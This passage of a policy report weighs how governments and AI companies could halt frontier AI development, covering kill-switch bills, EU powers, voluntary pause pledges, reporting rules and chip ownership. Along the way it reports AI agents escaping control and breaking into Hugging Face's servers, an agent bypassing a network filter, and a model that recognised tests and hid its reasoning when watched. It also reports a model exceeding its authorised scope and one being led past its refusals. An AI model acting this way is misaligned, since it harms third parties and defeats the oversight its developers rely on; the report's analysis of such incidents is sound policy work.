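Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 episode, in which it says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Read strictly, the bill might not have applied to either.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that one of the models had never been released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and models that are breaking into another company's servers are no longer in one, so the red-teaming exclusion wouldn't apply. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the breach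 fell under that term.

The bill may cover some unreleased models. Release matters in deciding which companies are covered, but a system counts as covered technology on its development cost alone. A company that qualified through one product might therefore have the same duties for an expensive model it had never released. A developer that sold nothing would not be covered, nor would a government laboratory that kept its work to itself.

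The Fable 5 problem fits even less well. Amazon's researchers got the model to give help it was supposed to refuse. It did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors, and no one has reported that it caused any damage. The revenue test would also have excluded Fable 5, which was three days old and had earned nothing in 2025, unless the department counted earlier Claude models as the same technology.

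The bill would give the government a fairly careful kill switch for individual models, but not an off switch. The more serious gap is that it hardly deals with training. Its list of shutdown abilities doesn't mention training runs. The secretary's power to order "proportionate" action might cover them, but only after an incident. Officials who believed that a run in progress was about to produce something catastrophic would have to wait until a system misbehaved.

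Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks even this goes too far. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says that OpenAI's models did roughly what they had been told to do. He also says the government is very unlikely to use such a law in time to stop an intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. Companies might treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need. American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the burden would fall on American developers.

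The Fable 5 case weakens Thierer's point about speed, since one letter took two models offline the same evening, though he is right that an intrusion may be over before officials hear of it. His argument about abuse is better, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the risk of abuse is also a reason to want the bill, which requires a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. Commerce had to meet very few of those requirements in June. Thierer also compares the bill to the years of approvals that held back American drones, but the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model.

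The bill's sponsors say that no law currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. Supporters add that customers will trust AI more if someone can stop it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This argument is plausible for banks and hospitals choosing a supplier, but it would be much less persuasive for a power to stop training, which customers do not buy.

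On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. There is also a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Europe's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also call on the developer to reduce a serious risk and, under Article 93, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent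 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power to order a model withdrawn from the market is closer to an off switch than anything in American law. The Commission can act without waiting for ten deaths or treating a chatbot's answer as an export. But withdrawal from the European market leaves a model running everywhere else. The act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If an American company trained a model in the United States and used it only to speed up its own research there, the Commission would have little power to stop it.

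### What a law passed in advance would add

A new law would make little difference to how quickly a government could take a public model offline, since the Commerce Department needed only one letter to do it. It could send the same letter to every leading American developer on the same evening, and most would probably comply at first.

Stopping training is different, because officials would first have to find a legal basis for the order. A statute could settle in advance who decides, on what evidence, and which companies and data centres must obey. It could also require companies to prepare to carry out such orders. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone because it had no way to carry out the narrower order it had received. Congress can legislate quickly when it is frightened, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a law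 written that quickly would be vague about training runs and would come too late if the dangerous run finished first.

A clear statute would help even more in court. Developers could still challenge a halt on other grounds, such as free speech, but they could no longer argue that Congress had never granted the power. A rival government deciding whether to hold back its own companies would also want to know that an American judge was unlikely to cancel the halt within months.

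A government's power over unreleased models depends entirely on what the law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly exclude them, as does Europe's power of withdrawal. An off-switch statute would have to cover training explicitly, apply to developers with no customers, and let officials act on a credible danger before anything had gone wrong. Such a law would be hard to pass because it would give the government power over developers' next models, whereas they lose little under Lieu's bill. Even that much milder bill had spent four months in committee.

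## Can companies' own promises to stop replace a state-backed switch?

An AI company can stop its own training run without a law requiring it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their training in 2026. Companies' promises to stop can supply useful parts of an off switch, but they can't replace a state-backed one. A company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and some of its rivals may never have promised anything.

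### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it until they are. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong quoted the usual wording, which includes a promise to "delay AI deployment and/or development" where necessary.

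Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of such commitments. The announcement of its third version (Anthropic, 2026) gives biology as an example. Earlier versions required stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Because these were ready, Anthropic did not have to stop anything. A harder case would be a model that crosses the threshold a year before the safeguards are ready.

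A company's promise to stop appeals to supporters of the middle position because it requires no chip register or treaty. The company already knows where its chips are and what they are running. It also pays only for tests and for preparing the safeguards until a model reaches the threshold. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise, because those who think the capability is decades away expect never to have to keep it.

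Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has done much to develop the idea. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compares if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases early and then improves. He argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, while detailed regulation written now might be badly conceived, so companies should try something, notice what goes wrong and revise it. He wants critics to focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions.

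Frequent revision is a sensible way to develop safety practices, but it is much less suitable for a promise to stop, which has to hold when the company would most like to change it. A rival deciding whether to hold back would find such revision worrying.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

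The main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was a collective action problem. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind while the others carried on. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

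In his post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the pledge was never as firm as many people thought.

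Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Outsiders may well learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, but they can't assume that it will stop a training run if a safeguard is missing. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued four versions of the policy in about 13 weeks.

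OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In 2025 it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit worried about AI risk. Under the two companies' policies, if one other developer released a dangerous model without safeguards and took the lead, OpenAI could weaken its own protections and Anthropic would have no duty to pause.

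Anthropic's economic argument is probably right, but any leading company could make it. This is a reason to doubt every unilateral pledge to stop, including those from companies that have not yet had to keep one.

### The companies stopped anyway

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies began suspending work without a government order. The immediate cause was OpenAI's loss of control over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The later stoppages, and another from November, are described below.

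| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks | Its own staff |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Its own staff |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its own staff and, for the evaluations, the outside partners |
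| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Its own staff |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Anyone, since the model did not appear |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Its own staff and perhaps its embedded evaluators |

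The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

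These pauses were expensive, and they count against the view that a company will never stop while its rivals keep going. OpenAI's pause of its largest run looked much like an if-then commitment in practice. The company had found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking, so it stopped to tighten security and run more tests.

80,000 Hours reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When researchers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it in September anyway. An if-then commitment depends on its test, and a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. A cautious company could treat an inconclusive test as a failed one, as Anthropic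 did with Opus 4, but that is much easier when the safeguards are ready and the company gives up little by being cautious.

Outsiders could not verify most of the pauses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated what the Hugging Face agents had done, but its investigation did not show whether OpenAI had later stopped training. Checking for idle chips would not have shown this either, because a company that suspends one training run can use the same chips for something else. Outsiders could see only the shelved release, and OpenAI could still have kept using that model internally.

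Anthropic's November delay shows how hard it is to judge a pause from outside. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining to improve the new model's security and alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. A critic on X replied that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was calling the delay restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, quotes the exchange and reports that in late October Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, because companies can be sued for misleading investors, but it doesn't establish why the model was late.

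All the pauses of known length lasted weeks, while the kind of halt Barnett and Scher describe would last months or years.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei has conceded that voluntary restraint is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development by helping to build their successors. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

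By pacing he does not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and independent evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
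- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI soon did the same. The third step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. So Amodei allows for a worldwide pause, as the last stage of a process that starts with much easier agreements. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime, which may make China less willing to take part.

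By the end of November Amodei wanted a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises what they would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block a model that fails;
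- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

The fourth principle is the speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version with a 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and safety research is exempt. Amodei says the period could grow, but for now it is between a sixth and a quarter of what he wants Congress to impose on everyone. He writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. The difference between 14 and 90 days is a fair indication of how much caution a company will give up because its rivals have made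 no similar promise.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is an if-then commitment with no threshold or test. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of the essay, but finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer matters for an off switch because a supporter who objects only to stopping unilaterally has good reason to want the international machinery, while one who objects to any pause may want it to stay weak.

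Mowshowitz's more practical complaint is that the proposals lack a means of enforcement. A company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and he doubts that anyone could write the requirement tightly enough to prevent this. He notes that Anthropic already keeps two documents, one to comply with California's frontier AI law and the other its own scaling policy. Testing and auditing have the same weakness unless someone has the power to act on a bad result. Amodei's proposal to let the government block models is meant to provide that power, which no voluntary commitment can.

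### How much can embedded evaluators see?

Embedded evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for an off switch. If trusted outsiders worked inside every leading American company, a president who ordered a halt could find out quickly whether training had stopped, without waiting for new chips or monitoring equipment.

Evaluators' access is already narrower than Amodei describes. Mowshowitz writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. A rival company or a foreign government would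 therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

The evaluators' independence is also a problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. None of this shows that either evaluator is biased. But Dario Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside banks on behalf of a regulator and whom the banks can't dismiss. A company could withdraw access from evaluators it had invited in just when they had something serious to report.

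### Could the companies promise to stop together?

A joint promise would address Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its own, since each company would stop only if the others did. State lawmakers asked for something similar nine days before Amodei's first essay. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The five signatories, who had led the passage of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, did not want the framework to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could legislate. Their one-page statement leaves the pace, triggers and penalties to the companies.

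American antitrust law makes a pacing agreement between AI companies risky. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm says existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

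Some competition lawyers think the antitrust danger is exaggerated. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. But officials point to 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats, which does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can therefore be fairly confident that they may exchange safety research, but much less confident that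 they may agree to stop training, as a halt would require.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also quoted in Clubic, suggests that the companies should have proposed common safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. That might survive in court, but it would be a weaker commitment, because a company that finished the protocol quickly could go back to racing.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks both could protect established companies from new competitors. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that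 by October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a few companies that could lawfully agree to limit output might use that permission for their own gain. A government order avoids most of the problem, because companies that obey the same statute have made no agreement with one another, and officials rather than competitors decide when the restriction ends. Amodei's first essay similarly concludes that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

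### What a government would still have to supply

A government that wanted an off switch could use much of what companies have already learned. Any statute would need a condition for using the switch, and developers have spent three years writing capability thresholds, testing for them and finding out which ones are too vague. Their staff have also had some practice in stopping, including choosing which training to suspend and which safety work to continue. Officials would otherwise have to make those choices for the first time in an emergency.

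The government would have to make the stop last. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Directors can defend a six-week delay to shareholders who bought on that basis, but they may be unable to defend a two-year delay while competitors release new products. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back pretraining. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

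A switch would also have to cover companies that had promised nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call for a joint slowdown, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their own models because customers won't buy dangerous products. An American law could bind Meta without his agreement, but it could not bind Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Only the Chinese government could order Moonshot to stop work on the next one.

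## What do existing reporting rules already tell governments?

Companies already have to tell governments a fair amount about frontier models they have built, but very little about which models are in training and almost nothing about where the chips are. An official carrying out a halt would need to know both of the latter. The United States required companies to report both for a little over a year, until President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

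### What an official would need to know

A government that decided to halt frontier training would need answers to five questions:

- Who has large clusters of AI chips, and where are they? An order needs an addressee, and inspectors need a building to visit.
- Which large training runs are under way or about to start? Otherwise nobody can check that a run has stopped.
- What can the most capable models do? The answer helps to decide whether a halt is necessary and whether it must cover the use of models as well as training.
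- What has gone wrong? A serious accident or a near miss is a likely reason for a halt.
- Who holds the weights of the most capable models? Stopping training does nothing about copies that somebody can already run.

Information about AI capabilities and accidents helps a government decide whether to order a halt, but it needs to know about computing clusters and training runs to enforce one.

### What the rules ask for

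The main rules differ in whom they cover and when companies must report. The last row describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Threshold | What companies report | Recipient | Timing | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model has passed or will pass the threshold; serious incidents; technical documents on request | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing; incidents without undue delay | Yes |
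| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, a report on each model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | By release; every three months; incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Much the same, plus registration of the developer | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
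| US review under Executive Order 14409 | A classified measure of hacking ability | Access to the model itself | Federal security agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Yes, but voluntary |
| China's filing rules | None in FLOP; they cover public services that could sway opinion | Training data sources and a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch, in practice | Yes |
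| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for big spenders | Much the same as California, plus registration | US Commerce Department | Incidents within 72 hours | No, in committee |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act calls the Illinois law "closely related" to the California and New York laws. The summary says the federal bill would take over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting from the states, and none of these three requires a list of chips.

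The next table checks the rules against the five questions, and adds the revoked American order of 2023 for comparison.

| Rule | Clusters | Runs under way | Capabilities | Incidents | Holders of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Partly | Yes | Serious ones | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | In summary | Mostly those that injure people | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | In summary | Some | No |
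| Executive Order 14409 | No | If the developer volunteers | Hacking only, if the developer volunteers | No | No |
| China's filing rules | No | No | Mainly what the model will say | Illegal content | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | No | Yes | Yes, including stolen weights | No |
| 2023 order (revoked) | The very largest | Yes | Safety test results | No | Yes |

None of the rules in force requires a company to say where its chips are. Reports also tend to arrive after training, although the EU's rule is a partial exception.

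### Incidents that nobody has to report

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, describes its purpose as tracking the frontier of AI research and alerting policymakers to serious risks. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Any other harm is reportable only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property.

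On a plain reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this law. Nobody was hurt, and no one has reported damage on that scale. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, which might apply here. But it exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour, so OpenAI could have argued that the breach was exempt.

California's theft rule is worse for anyone planning a halt. A government would want to know about a theft at once, when the thief may have only one copy, but California may not learn of it until the thief has used the model to injure someone. The EU's voluntary code of practice is better because signatories should report stolen weights within five days.

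The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would remove the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they knew enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, so even a strict deadline would have started late. Two other House bills cover incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report them to the Homeland Security Department, according to Broadband Breakfast. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which has one Republican sponsor, went to committee in June, according to LegiScan.

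### What officials learn about capabilities

The US government probably knows more about capabilities than about anything else on the list. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Five companies, not including Meta, had agreed to give it early access. The centre has no permanent basis in law, so a future commerce secretary could close it.

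The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a separate review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of how well they can attack computer systems. A model very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the review. Developers may ask for a decision while a model is still under development, so officials could in principle learn about a training run in progress. But the order rules out a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company could choose to say nothing.

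Officials reviewed a draft of the detailed rules with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House finalised the rules that month but had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy prevents a rival government from judging how much American officials know, though it doesn't prevent those officials from learning what they need. A credible off switch depends partly on rivals being able to make that judgement.

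The White House accord that six companies signed in September also depends on the companies' cooperation. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation through internal controls and independent audits (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### When do governments hear about a training run?

The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice of large training runs. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP or will reach it. According to the act's preamble, companies allocate computing power before a large run, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A company that planned such a run from the outset should therefore notify the Commission near the start of the run.

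The European notice has two weaknesses as preparation for a halt. The developer has to show only that the model meets the threshold, not identify the data centre training it. The duty to notify, like the Commission's power of withdrawal, also does not clearly apply to a laboratory that trains a model outside the EU for its own use.

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started a large enough training run, but it doesn't have to tell anyone at that point. Its report on a new model is due only when it releases the model. At the sustained speed used earlier, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the company then spent some weeks testing the model before release, the state might first read about it four or five months after training began.

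Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is useful because companies may keep their most capable models in-house for months before release, and a summary might reveal one early. However, a developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, and the summary has to cover the risks but doesn't have to list models or runs.

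China's rules are further from what a halt would need. They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and exempt research and development that stays inside the company. Regulators look mainly at training data and at whether the model produces forbidden content. The Chinese government may know a lot about its companies' chips through state investors, energy planning and informal contact, but the companies' filings under these rules would not give it a list of clusters to show the US.

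The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register before it could develop or operate a frontier model. A developer counts as large if it has at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so the bill would cover some companies that sell very little. The registration form asks for the company's names, its American offices, its main owners and three contacts. This would give an official ordering a halt people to call, but no list of the company's data centres.

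The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed verification organisations and give them access to staff and systems. These organisations would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. In an emergency, an official could learn a lot from them, as from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. Their reports would go to the department that could act on them, because the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development.

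One clause would weaken the bill over time by letting the department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, more of the runs that matter could fall below the threshold.

Three sponsors from each party introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no bill text had followed a week later. Even if Congress passed the original bill this month, registration would not start until December 2027.

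### The American register that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to demand information that current rules leave out. Companies developing models above 10^26 FLOP had to report current and planned training, safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total power.

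"Large enough" meant a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. That is about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if one counts the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. The cluster of 30,000 H100s in the example above would have been well below that threshold. The order would have required a report on its training run but not on the cluster itself. Because the cluster rule covered only very large sites, it would have missed many of the places where a secret run could take place.

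The order told the Commerce Department to require the first reports within 90 days. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any covered run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. No current rule provides as much as six months' notice.

Commerce never finalised the rule. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That left the proposed rule with no policy to carry out. Whatever the government had learned about clusters by then is now much less useful, because companies have since built new ones and bought newer chips.

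This episode shows that a government that already knows which companies to ask can demand reports within about three months, much faster than it could develop new monitoring hardware. However, the requirement disappeared with a change of president. A statute would be harder to remove, but Congress has not passed one.

### What small change would help most?

Several proposals would have companies report earlier. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data, training objectives and methods. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that companies share early signs of dangerous capabilities when they first find them, before deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start by having companies notify the government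 of planned frontier training runs.

For a halt, advance notice of training runs would be more useful than further reports on capabilities, which American officials already receive for many models. The most useful small amendment to the FRONTIER Act would require companies to give a month's notice of any run above the threshold, stating the planned compute, dates and data centres. If a run took three months, officials would have about four months to ask questions or prepare an order. They could also check a company's claim to have paused. When Anthropic said in November that it had postponed pretraining, officials could have compared the data centre's activity with the dates and site in such a notice.

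A register of clusters would be even more valuable, because it would include sites where nobody had declared a run. But it would be a bigger change, because many clusters belong to cloud companies and investors that don't train frontier models themselves, and the FRONTIER Act does not cover them. A developer's notice that named the data centre would identify a rented cluster, but notices would miss clusters that were idle or serving customers when the notice was due. An owner could use those clusters for secret training after a halt began.

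California came close to regulating computing clusters in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made operators of large clusters identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was to the bill's focus on the largest models, so the veto is weak evidence that cluster rules are politically impossible. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the later SB 53, which left out the requirement to identify customers.

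A notice requirement is much milder than a licence because a company could begin training without waiting for an answer. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents notice as a possible first step towards mandatory risk assessments and then a requirement for regulatory approval, like those for rocket launches and some biological experiments. A company that objects to needing approval therefore has a reason to oppose the notice requirement too.

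## Could the AI chips already sold be found after a decision to halt?

If governments ordered a halt and did not already have a register of AI chips, they could probably account for most of the world's AI computing power within a few weeks, because a handful of companies own it. The last few per cent could take years to find, and might be enough to train a frontier model in secret.

### Who owns the chips

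By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, allowing three months between sale and use. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast of tenfold growth in two years. If it is right, the total sold will reach about 60 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so an official who wanted to find their training runs would have to ask the cloud companies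 that rent chips to them.

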